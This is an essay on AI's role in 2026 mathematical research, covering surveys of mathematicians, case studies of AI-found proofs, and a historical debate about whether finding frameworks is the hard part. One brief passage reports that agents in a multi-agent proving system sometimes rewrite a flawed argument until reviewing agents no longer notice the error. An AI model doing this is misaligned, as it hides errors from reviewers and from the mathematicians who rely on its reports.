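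Disclosed use also varies a lot by field. Authors reported substantive use in 13 percent of papers in metric geometry and 12 percent in combinatorics, but only about 2 percent in numerical analysis and partial differential equations. Many combinatorics problems take only a few lines to state, so this is roughly the pattern we would see if AI helps most with competition-style problems. But Jin and colleagues point out that disclosure habits and the tastes of early adopters could also explain the differences.

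### Searching, coding and calculating

For the Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter talked to more than 20 mathematicians at their field's main congress in July 2026. They most often mentioned using AI to learn about techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would apply to the problem at hand. Now an AI can identify the few results that matter, and Neckrasov is more motivated to read them.

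Terence Tao gave a similar list in March. He uses AI to search the literature, write code, make plots, run long but routine calculations and test whether an approach is worth pursuing, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a summary on OpenAI's own forum. A search that once took hours or weeks now takes minutes. In 2024 Tao had compared an OpenAI model to a mediocre graduate student, but he now said AI "saves more time than it wastes." Because he loses less when an idea fails, he can try crazier ones. He still found the models much less useful for deep original ideas.

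Most of these tasks are not competition-style problems. Some belong to the slower work that Tao had told olympiad students to expect, and he says AI now speeds that up too. So AI could help a mathematician with a good part of a research project even if few of the steps resembled olympiad problems. The argument about competition skill omits this possibility.

AI can also search for examples. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez told Understanding AI that ChatGPT had constructed a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule) with special properties he needed. He thought it would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program, though it was only one part of a larger project. An example can also refute a conjecture. Jin and colleagues looked at papers with substantive AI use and counted 510 named open problems that the authors described as fully resolved. For 181 of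 them, the answer was that the conjecture is false. The count doesn't show whether the AI or a person found each counterexample.

Younger mathematicians report more mixed experiences. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. They recruited people through colleagues and word of mouth, and warn against treating the survey as rigorous data. They published about half of the written answers, chosen at random, which at least guards against picking the most striking ones.

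One respondent can now very quickly find a technical lemma in a textbook of thousands of pages. Another produces code dozens or hundreds of times faster, but ends up with too much of it to review in full. A third often finds that AI tools slow the work down. The tools have suggested programming commands that don't exist and kept giving wrong definitions, and checking their answers takes this respondent longer than using books and asking professors.

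Other people's use of AI can also slow mathematicians down. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper closely related to a current project. The respondent couldn't understand the statement of the paper's main theorem, and none of the human authors could explain it clearly. The project had been stuck for several weeks.

Some mathematicians also use AI to check their drafts, with uneven results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a number theory paper in which leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in 12 rounds of review. An error-checking program that used an older model then found one. A developer of such programs wrote the notes, so this may be a favourable example.

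### Lemmas and missing steps

If the argument about AI and competitions is right, we would expect mathematicians to hand their lemmas to AI, and many do. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues says that a lemma that once took a few days can now take an hour. Another spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and an AI then immediately found a much shorter one. This respondent has stopped proving such lemmas by hand and concentrates on the conceptual side, but is not sure whether this is good.

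Neckrasov works much as Tao imagined in 2024, with the AI as a co-pilot. Before asking for a proof, he has a picture of the project and the methods he wants to use. He tells the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow, and it fills in the details.

AI doesn't always help. One respondent tested an AI on a kind of lemma it was supposed to be good at. The AI correctly said that the lemma was true and called it well known, but it failed to produce a reference and its proof was faulty. The respondent called the exercise a waste of time and money. Another respondent often asks an AI to carry out an idea for solving a problem. Typically it either finds a counterexample or returns a "target" lemma that is almost harder than the original problem. Tao complained of the same thing in 2024. But this second respondent revises the approach after each failure and sometimes makes real progress,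 so a mathematician can still learn something from a bad decomposition.

One published case of filling in a missing step concerns k-differentials. A k-differential gives a surface a flat geometry except at certain special points. The space of all k-differentials of a given type can consist of separate pieces, and an invariant called the spin parity, which is either even or odd, helps tell them apart. In 2022 Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron worked out the parity for surfaces shaped like a sphere or a doughnut, but their answer depended on an unproved statement about whole numbers.

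Chen and Gendron's conjecture concerns an odd number k of at least 3 and a whole number n such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Let m = (k − 1)/2, and let N(n) be the number of pairs of whole numbers b₁ and b₂ from 1 to m that add up to more than m and satisfy b₂ ≡ nb₁ (mod k). They conjectured that N(n) is even exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is even. For example, when k = 7 and n = 3, the pairs are (1, 3) and (3, 2), so N(3) and (7 + 1)/4 both equal 2, which is even.

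Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Parity of k-Differentials in Genus Zero and One*, describe how Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, found the proof. They gave it the conjecture and nothing else, neither the geometry nor a hint about methods. Its proof uses the sum

F(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The conjecture then follows from two lemmas:

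- N(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n).
- If a shares no factor with k, then F(a) is even when a is odd. When a is even, F(a) is even exactly when (k + 1)/4, rounded down, is even.

One of n and n + 1 is odd and contributes an even number, so whether N(n) is even depends only on the other. In the example, F(4) − F(3) = 4 − 2 = 2, as expected.

The second lemma comes from classical facts about the Jacobi symbol, which is 1 or −1 depending on a and k. For prime k, it shows whether a is a square modulo k. One formula gets the symbol from the parity of a sum of rounded-down fractions, and another from the parity of the number of remainders larger than m. When a is odd, F(a) is that sum plus that number. Both formulas give the same symbol, so the two terms have the same parity and F(a) is even.

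AxiomProver later proved the first lemma in Lean without human help, and its proof showed that one of the assumptions was unnecessary. A strong contestant could probably prove this lemma too, because it only requires tracking how each term changes when n increases by 1. The hard part was noticing that the conjecture was connected to Jacobi symbols, which nobody had done before.

A geometer could say that the AI filled in one missing step of an argument people had planned, while a number theorist could say that it found the main idea, divided the problem and proved one of the pieces. Both would be right, so a report that AI helped with "a step" doesn't show how much thought the step required. We also can't tell from this case how often such attempts work. Four of the five authors work for Axiom Math, and Dawei Chen and colleagues present the conjecture as a test case for the company's system.

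### When the human fills the gap

Google DeepMind built its AI co-mathematician for longer projects. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user and passes work to other agents, which search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review one another's work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes what three early users did with it.

Marc Lackenby tried a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. One can describe a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. For example, the generator a and the relation a² = 1 give a group with two elements. Without the relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a description like this, in which dropping any single relation makes the group infinite.

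The system tried to prove and disprove the statement at the same time. One agent searched by computer and found two descriptions without the property. These didn't settle the question, since the same groups may have other descriptions that do. While reviewing this work, another agent found a method that might prove the statement. The resulting proof had a gap, which a reviewing agent identified. But Lackenby saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and realized how to fill the gap. The answer to the question is yes, and Lackenby then generalized the result.

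Here the AI came up with the plan and Lackenby supplied the missing step, the reverse of Tao's co-pilot picture. An agent had already flagged where the argument failed, which probably saved him a lot of checking, but he still had to know the area well enough to see that the proof was worth fixing.

The other two users gave the system more to work with. Gergely Bérczi wrote it a note with the background to several conjectures about the coefficients of an expansion, along with a direction suggested by earlier work with AlphaEvolve. An agent calculated the first cases and found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2. It restricted the statement to larger n, discarded its first strategy and found another. When the paper came out, people were still checking the proofs of two of the conjectures. Semon Rezchikov asked about a technical problem from his research and received a lemma with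 an elegant proof that essentially settled it. The system also helped him abandon an approach he says he could easily have spent a week on.

These are the successful cases. The paper thanks more than 30 people for testing the system and acknowledges that some users found it less effective for their work. It also describes two ways the reviewing can fail. Sometimes an agent that can't repair an argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. In other cases the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with every revision. Zheng and colleagues add that when a project runs into an unexpected difficulty, the models are far worse than people at judging what to do next.

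### When the human simplifies

In some reports from late 2026, the AI has the main idea and people check and explain it. The AI disclosures in three papers on spanning trees, all from November 2026, differ widely. A spanning tree connects all the points of a network without any loops. If each link has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is one with the lowest total weight.

*Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) names four models from OpenAI and Anthropic but credits them only with help in writing. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the authors developed the ideas behind two main theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", a phrase that does not specify who contributed what.

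Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) give AI the most credit. Their paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, presents an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, which researchers had wanted for decades. In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

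*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains the mathematics behind a similar case in more detail. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody found one with a smaller exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that none exists, and assumed something similar about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. Anthropic's Claude refuted both assumptions. The new method for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps, which is useless in practice but enough to disprove the assumption.

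People had already worked out much of the plan. Years of earlier work had shown that a faster way to find triangles in certain sparse networks would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Researchers had mostly taken this as a sign that the triangle problem must be hard, but it also meant that a faster triangle algorithm was the only missing step toward speeding up the other two problems.

Claude found the missing piece in a new way to multiply matrices. Multiplying a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one produces a huge number of entries, but the triangle problem requires only a small fraction of them. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method calculates every entry through a branching tree of small multiplications. The new algorithm skips the branches that don't contribute to any of the required entries. With most fast methods this would save little, because the required entries would still depend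 on nearly all the branches. It works with Coppersmith's method because of an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. So two experts had been close to the right plan, and all the tools it required had been in print for more than 40 years. Claude found the right combination of these known tools for a known obstacle, without needing a new framework. The discovery still wasn't routine, since many people had good reason to look for it.

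The two authors worked to understand Claude's algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and derived further consequences. With Claude, they also found slightly faster versions, but left them out because they were much more complicated. Claude checked the main results in Lean. Another paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), gives an even simpler argument.

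### Did the help move from steps to ideas?

In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could get an expert unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison 2025). Six months later Tao described the models as useful assistants but not peers. By November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song had credited a model with all their main ideas, and Levent Alpöge had described how he proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. These reports suggest that AI moved from helping with steps to supplying ideas.

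The other cases fit this order less neatly. AxiomProver had already found the key idea for the conjecture about k-differentials by February, and the co-mathematician had given Lackenby a proof strategy by May, but many young mathematicians were still using AI for lemmas and literature searches in the autumn. AI seems to have begun supplying ideas more often and for more important problems, while people kept using it for steps.

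The data from Jin and colleagues show no clear change in the kinds of help mathematicians reported. Among papers with substantive use, 68 percent reported help with proofs in March and 70 percent in August. The share that reported help with formulating problems went from 10 to 7 percent, though the March figure comes from only seven papers. But the number of papers with substantive use grew from 73 in March to 632 in the first 20 days of August. If AI had begun to choose the problems, the share for problem formulation should have risen. A shift from help with small lemmas to help with main ideas wouldn't show up, because both count as proof construction. The data also end before the reports on 3SUM and spanning trees.

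Selective reporting makes the trend look steeper than it probably was. Mathematicians rarely write papers about a model failing to produce an idea, and a company that tests its system on many problems can publish only the best results. Famous problems also attract more attention than ordinary lemmas. We can learn from the October and November reports what AI could do on a few problems, but very little about what happens when a typical mathematician asks it for an idea.

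Yet authors may also have reasons to play down what AI did. One survey respondent doubted that people disclose their use truthfully. Another, who found AI useless, feared for their reputation because others now assume that everyone relies on it. Researchers compete for credit, so the statement by Khanna, Putterman and Song is more credible because they gave so much of it away. The statement by Alman and Vassilevska Williams is also credible, because Claude had found the algorithm before they started work on it and they could hardly have claimed the discovery.

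Even an honest author may not know where an idea came from. One respondent, who found AI at least as helpful as an adviser, said it is sometimes hard to tell whether the AI had an idea or the idea emerged from the conversation. The meaning of "step" can also change. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to handle the technical details and mathematicians to keep redefining what counts as a technical detail. If Deng is right, something authors call an idea this year may be called a detail next year, and surveys of this kind would understate the change.

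Some of the people who gain most from leaving the details to AI don't expect this division of labour to last. One respondent now spends less time on minor arguments and more on formulating problems and seeing how the pieces fit together, and gets more done as a result. But the respondent thinks AI might soon be better at those tasks too, perhaps within a year.

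## The argument that finding the framework is the hard part

Some of the mathematicians who leave lemmas to AI keep the conceptual side of their work for themselves. Critics of the argument about competition skill say that this conceptual side is the hard part, and that being good at lemmas is little help with it. Their case has three premises:

1. People can't look for a lemma until they have the concepts to state it.
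2. Nobody supplies a list of possible frameworks to choose from.
3. A model that trains on stated lemmas therefore practises proving them, which is a different skill from finding them.

The sum of two squares problem shows that some lemmas depend on new concepts. Nobody could have proposed that Gaussian integers factor in only one way before someone had thought of Gaussian integers.

Taken literally, the claim that there is no list of frameworks is false, because a definition in Lean is a finite piece of text and a computer could list all possible definitions, just as it could list all possible proofs. But while Lean can check at once whether a text proves a given lemma, no program can determine whether a new definition will be useful, and the person who proposes it may not know for years.

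If all three premises are true, a high score on lemmas doesn't show that a model can find frameworks. To conclude that the model can't find them, we would need to know how people have found frameworks and how much work remained afterwards.

### Grothendieck's rising sea

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, is the best-known advocate of theory. In his memoir, *Récoltes et Semailles* (Grothendieck, 1986), he compares a problem to a nut. One can attack it with a hammer and chisel, or soak it for weeks or months until "the shell opens like a perfectly ripened avocado" (translation from nLab). He also imagines a sea rising slowly around hard ground. In Colin McLarty's translation in *The Rising Sea* (2003), the theorem is "submerged and dissolved by some more or less vast theory" that goes well beyond the original problem.

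Grothendieck tested this approach on the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions that polynomial equations have in finite number systems. According to *the generalist* (2014), he cared less about the conjectures themselves than about showing that enough generality makes every hard problem easy. His student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest of the conjectures in 1974. Deligne worked mostly within Grothendieck's theory but finished the proof with a clever trick, which disappointed Grothendieck.

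So the theory was necessary for this proof, but it did not make the last step easy. When a theory does make the last step easy, the whole proof is easy only if we ignore the work of building the theory.

### Thurston's geometry

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medalist William Thurston criticizes the popular picture in which mathematicians start from given structures and look for a chain of deductions to given statements. One of his objections is that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from.

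Thurston's own example is the geometrization conjecture, which is roughly that one can cut any three-dimensional space of a certain kind into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. He proved it for a large class of spaces. He says that no group of mathematicians was heading toward either the conjecture or this proof, and that both went against 30 years of trends in topology. Most topologists thought of hyperbolic geometry, the most important of the eight, as an obscure side branch. When he tried to explain the proof, he recalls, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community."

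By contrast, Thurston says that when a group already shares a set of ideas, some theorems lie in its path and "will almost inevitably be proven by one person or another." This is a strong form of the framework argument, because it suggests that these theorems become almost predictable once the ideas are in place.

Thurston arrived at the conjecture after years of building up constructions, examples and proofs, so he was already proving things before he had the framework. He wrote that simply extending his own partial proof was unlikely to yield a full one, and he was right. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in 2002 and 2003 using very different ideas from those that had led Thurston to it. His proof used Ricci flow, a way of smoothing out a space's geometry that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982.

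*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston wrote the essay to defend his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited geometrization in an article critical of speculative mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but thought he avoided key issues, such as whether the written record contains proofs.

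He also claims that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than theorems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes a similar view and calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work. If they are right, an AI proof that nobody understands is worth much less than it seems. Their view is easy to confuse with the framework argument, but it gives no reason to think that AI will fail to find proofs.

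### Gowers's defence of problem-solving

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, defends areas of mathematics that have little grand theory. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (Gowers, 2000), he distinguishes mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build and understand theories. He argues that the important ideas in combinatorics, his own field, are often general principles that nobody has stated as a theorem, so the field is not just a collection of unrelated puzzles, as its critics claim.

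One of his examples is a famous proof by Paul Erdős about how many guests a party needs to guarantee a group of k people who all know each other or are all strangers to each other. Erdős showed that it needs at least 2^(k/2). For k = 20, the task is to show that 1,024 guests are not enough.

A suitable party is hard to construct by hand, so we toss a coin for each pair of guests. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs, so the chance that all its tosses agree is 2 × 2^(−190) = 2^(−189). There are fewer than 2^139 groups of 20, so a random party contains, on average, fewer than 2^(−50) groups whose tosses all agree. If every possible party contained at least one such group, the average would be at least 1, so some party contains none.

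Once someone says "choose at random", the rest is a calculation that a strong contestant could do. Gowers says that once a person learns this principle, some other problems switch "from being impossible to being almost trivial."

The example supports both sides. Even a field without much theory has ideas that somebody must find before the lemmas become easy, and Gowers says that such principles play the organizing role that deep general theorems play elsewhere. But this idea can be stated in one sentence. A model can learn it from a textbook and try it on every new problem with very little computation, which isn't true of a theory that takes years to build.

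Gowers also named the problem of finding how many party guests guarantee that k of them all know each other or k are all strangers. A simple argument shows that 4^k guests are always enough, or about 1.1 trillion when k = 20. Gowers had spent many months trying to replace the 4 with a smaller number. He thought that no trick made for this one problem would work and that a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe brought the bound below 3.993^k for large k. They introduced a new technique, which mathematicians soon adapted to related problems, but they didn't need a large theory.

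### Fermat's Last Theorem before it had a plan

In 1637 Fermat claimed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Cox's *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem* divides the history of the problem into three periods. The middle one runs from Leonhard Euler's death in 1783 to Gerhard Frey's work in the 1980s.

Mathematicians did have a list of subproblems during that time, because the theorem holds for all n if it holds for n = 4 and every odd prime. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved it for many primes by studying when numbers of a certain kind factor in only one way, and by 1993 computer calculations had covered every exponent up to four million. But there are infinitely many primes, so proving the theorem one exponent at a time could never complete the proof. Mathematicians needed a finite list, and the one that eventually worked depended on two later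 concepts.

One of these is an elliptic curve, such as y² + y = x³ − x². For a prime p, we can count the pairs of remainders x and y that satisfy this equation modulo p and subtract the count from p. For p = 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 such pairs, so we get −2, −1, 1 and −2.

Now take a product that seems to have nothing to do with the curve:

X · (1 − X)²(1 − X²)²(1 − X³)² … · (1 − X¹¹)²(1 − X²²)²(1 − X³³)² …

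Multiplying out the product gives X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + 2X⁶ − 2X⁷ + ⋯. The coefficients of X², X³, X⁵ and X⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, the same numbers as before. Ribet (1995) explains in *Galois Representations and Modular Forms* that the two sequences agree at every prime except 11. The product defines a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. An elliptic curve is called modular if some modular form matches it in this way.

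The modularity conjecture is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It grew out of work by Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (Wiles, 1995), it became widely known only in 1967, when André Weil included it in a paper as an exercise for the interested reader.

Frey connected the conjecture to Fermat's claim in 1985. Suppose that a^ℓ + b^ℓ = c^ℓ for some prime ℓ of at least 5, and consider the elliptic curve

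y² = x(x − a^ℓ)(x + b^ℓ).

The right side is zero at 0, a^ℓ and −b^ℓ. The gaps between these three numbers are a^ℓ, b^ℓ and a^ℓ + b^ℓ, which equals c^ℓ. The square of their product is (abc)^(2ℓ), a perfect ℓth power. Apart from a power of 2, this is the curve's discriminant, a basic measure of its arithmetic. Frey argued that a curve with such an unusual discriminant should not be modular, though he didn't have a full proof. Ribet notes that Yves Hellegouarch and others had already seen links between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves.

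Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what Frey's argument still needed. People first thought the missing piece would be easy, so they called it "Conjecture ε", after the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. It turned out to be subtle, and Ribet proved it in 1986. Every modular form has a level, which is 11 for the product above. Ribet's theorem implies that if Frey's curve were modular, there would be a form of the same type at level 2. No such form exists below level 11, so the curve can't be modular.

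By the summer of 1986 Fermat's Last Theorem therefore had a short plan:

- A counterexample would give an elliptic curve with Frey's properties.
- No modular elliptic curve has these properties.
- Every semistable elliptic curve is modular. (Semistability is a technical condition that Frey's curve meets.)

Only the last of these was still open. According to *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a Rutgers University page, Frey's work was the first to show that Fermat's claim followed from a deep structural result that most number theorists believed.

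This is strong evidence that lemmas can depend on a framework. Fermat and Kummer could not have stated the plan. A contestant who was given the curve could do the calculation with the gaps in a minute, but it took a specialist to think of the curve and see why it mattered.

Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence that solving a famous problem means inventing a framework. Mathematicians had already developed elliptic curves and modular forms for other reasons, and Frey connected Fermat's equation to them.

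### What remained after Ribet's proof

Andrew Wiles began working on the open part as soon as he heard of Ribet's result. Each elliptic curve has certain information associated with it modulo 3, modulo 9, modulo 27 and so on. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved a theorem showing that the information modulo 3 usually comes from a modular form. Wiles wanted to show that, when it does, the information modulo every higher power of 3 does too. To do so, he compared two algebraic structures called rings. One describes every plausible way to extend the information modulo 3, and the other describes only the extensions that come from modular forms. If the rings are the same, all the extensions are modular.

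His introduction gives an unusually detailed account of how the steps came about:

| Step | How it came about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Working with powers of 3 | Wiles first tried powers of 2, then saw that Langlands and Tunnell's theorem gave a starting point for 3 | After several months |
| Extending the theory of one ring to a further type of curve | Wiles set this as a task for a student, Ravi Ramakrishna | Autumn 1989 to autumn 1991 |
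| A numerical test for whether the rings are the same | A paper by Ernst Kunz and an account by John Tate, both on general algebra, gave him the clues | Spring 1991 |
| Curves to which the theorem for 3 doesn't apply | Wiles read a paper by Barry Mazur and found a way to use 5 as well | May 1993 |
| A bound on the size of a certain group | Wiles extended a method of Matthias Flach, found a gap, and returned to an approach he had dropped | August 1991 to September 1994 |

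Ramakrishna's task comes closest to the picture of research as proving stated lemmas. His adviser knew what was needed and why, and much of the theory existed, but the work still took Ramakrishna, then a doctoral student, two years.

Wiles announced the whole proof in June 1993, but that autumn the argument for the bound turned out to be incomplete. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994, and they failed to repair it. They then tried powers of 2 again and got stuck in August. In September Wiles looked at the failed argument one last time, mainly to work out exactly what was wrong with it. He suddenly saw that generalizing a result by Ehud de Shalit would complete the approach he had dropped in 1991. Henri Darmon had encouraged him to reconsider that approach in February, but Wiles had ignored the suggestion. Faltings (1995) notes in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and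 A. Wiles* that the paper Wiles wrote with Taylor avoids the gap rather than closing it.

Thurston had used Wiles's announcement to show how quickly experts can judge a proof by its high-level ideas. The experts were right about the ideas, but one missing bound occupied two leading specialists for most of a year, so finding the framework was not the only hard part. The missing step was also unlike a competition problem, because it depended on choosing between two approaches, and Wiles had chosen the wrong one.

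Most of the ingredients of Wiles's proof already existed. He calls its key development "a new and surprising link between two strong but distinct traditions in number theory." Several of his breakthroughs came when he read a paper and saw that a result in it applied to his problem. Gowers, who describes himself as an outsider to algebraic number theory, says that progress there often comes from combining a wide range of existing results.

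Wiles's methods then made further plans possible. Darmon (2007) reports in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* that four mathematicians, including Taylor, extended the result to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers six years after Wiles's announcement. In 1995 Ribet wrote that a broader conjecture by Serre seemed intractable and that "one is at a loss for a strategy". By 2009 Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger had proved it by building on Wiles's approach.

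### What "hard" means

Once we know a proof, its steps can look more routine than they were. Gowers says random choice was an obvious thing to try in the party problem "with hindsight", but he gives another case where the method seemed hopeless. Dvoretzky's theorem implies that every symmetric convex body in a high enough dimension has a slice that is almost an ellipsoid. Vitali Milman proved this by taking a random slice, although one would expect a random slice of an irregular body to be irregular too. Mathematicians now know a general principle that makes the result unsurprising.

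Hindsight also affects how we judge frameworks, because a theory that worked looks like the natural one and we forget those that led nowhere. People can misjudge a step's difficulty beforehand too, as the name "Conjecture ε" shows. So how hard an old idea looks today is weak evidence for either side.

Few mathematicians find new frameworks, but that is weak evidence that finding them is hard. Mathematicians get more credit for theorems than for definitions, so the best of them may spend their time on theorems instead. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis says that solving a well-known conjecture permanently raised his status, though he thinks much more highly of the definitions that made the solution possible.

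"Hard" could also mean that finding the framework takes a long time. Wiles needed eight years, and Thurston spent years developing his intuition for three-dimensional spaces. Some of that time went into reading, calculating examples and following approaches that failed. AI can do all of these faster, so we can't infer how long a machine would take from how long people took.

The most serious concern for AI is that finding frameworks may be hard to teach. A model can practise on millions of lemmas because a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, but nothing can judge a new definition that quickly. Some partial tests exist, such as checking whether a definition shortens existing proofs or leads to conjectures that hold up in calculations. These tests would miss a concept that proves useful only after decades, as human referees also do.

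### Could a search find a framework?

*The Second Machine Turn* (2025) describes mathematics as recognizing patterns in computation and building frameworks to explain them. If that is roughly right, an AI could start by looking for patterns. For the modularity conjecture, for example, a computer could compare a table of solution counts for elliptic curves with a table of coefficients of modular forms and find the matches without an explanation of why they occur.

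Calculations did play a part in the real history. According to Ribet, computer work by Jean-François Mestre convinced Serre that his broader conjecture was plausible. Thurston, too, worked from a large stock of examples. But somebody had to think of comparing the two tables, and making them already required the concepts of an elliptic curve and a modular form. A machine could compare thousands of pairs of tables, but it would also find many meaningless coincidences. Even after people noticed the pattern, it took decades to prove that it holds for every elliptic curve.

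An essay from August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, says that no AI has yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. It describes current systems as very strong at recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep theory. It also grants that choosing the right direction and recognizing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity.

By that standard, Frey's discovery was largely a recombination, and so was much of Wiles's proof. The weakness the essay describes may therefore put fewer famous problems out of AI's reach than one would expect. The number depends largely on how many open problems are like Fermat's Last Theorem in 1985, when the concepts existed and someone had to connect them, and how many are like it in 1850, when the concepts didn't exist.

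### Evidence that would count against each side

The framework argument would be much weaker if AI used known tools to solve problems that experts had expected to need a new framework. The experts would have to say so in advance, as Gowers did about the party problem, because it is too easy to decide afterwards that a solved problem never needed a new framework. The evidence against the argument would be even stronger if an AI solved a problem using concepts it had invented and mathematicians then found those concepts useful for other problems.

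The argument that competition skill is enough for AI to do research would be much weaker if models could prove nearly every lemma people gave them but made little progress on problems without a plan. It would also be weaker if people had already published the plan for most of the famous problems AI solved, because those solutions would show only that models can complete plans.

One could also train a model only on mathematics written before 1985 and ask it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If it came up with Frey's curve and the link to modularity, it would have found a plan inside an existing framework. Using only mathematics from before 1850 would test whether a model could invent the framework, which is harder, but there might be too little text from that period to train a capable model. Testing today's models on Fermat's Last Theorem wouldn't help, because their training data all includes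 discussions of Frey's curve.

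## Open problems that AI solved, from Erdős's lists to October 2026

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 provide some evidence on whether research mathematics breaks down into competition-style problems. We can classify each solution as a chain of routine steps, a single unexpected construction or a new framework. The argument about competition skill predicts chains of routine steps, while a new framework would show that AI can do the part its critics consider hardest. A construction could support either side, depending on how much planning it took to find.

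### Seven hundred problems from one list

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's online database. The table shows how mathematicians graded the results.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Solutions that the agent considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
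| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the reading Erdős intended | 13 |
| New answers, as far as anyone could tell | 4 |

Fifty of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions answered a question Erdős can't have meant, often a trivial one. When a statement is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the easiest interpretation. Nine of the other 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of those solutions there and solved the other four problems independently.

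The four new answers amount to a success rate of 0.6 percent, and two of them settled only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues' experts thought none would make a research paper by itself, although one led to a paper after mathematicians and AI generalized it. The database listed problem 1089 as open even though an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered it. The paper's authors seem not to have known that they were solving an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these questions stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". One mathematician told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and their solutions rarely have wider implications, so people had little reason to look for the easy ones.

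In the spring of 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". He also warned of a "big sea of unreported failures". Feng and colleagues reported their failures, so their study is more informative than most announcements. But the study's elementary solutions support the argument about competition skill only for problems that few people had seriously tried.

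Lists like Bloom's may also make AI's successes resemble competition problems more than research usually does. Jin and colleagues individually describe 50 AI results on open problems, 14 of which concern Erdős problems, which tend to have short, self-contained statements.

### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a well-known Erdős problem. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. A month earlier, Bloom had put it on a list of ten favourites, partly to show that Erdős's problems aren't all trivial.

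Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65.

The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, from 8 at distance √5 to 16 at √65 and 32 at √1,105 (1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17). But the primes get larger, so the grid must grow quickly to make room for these distances, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

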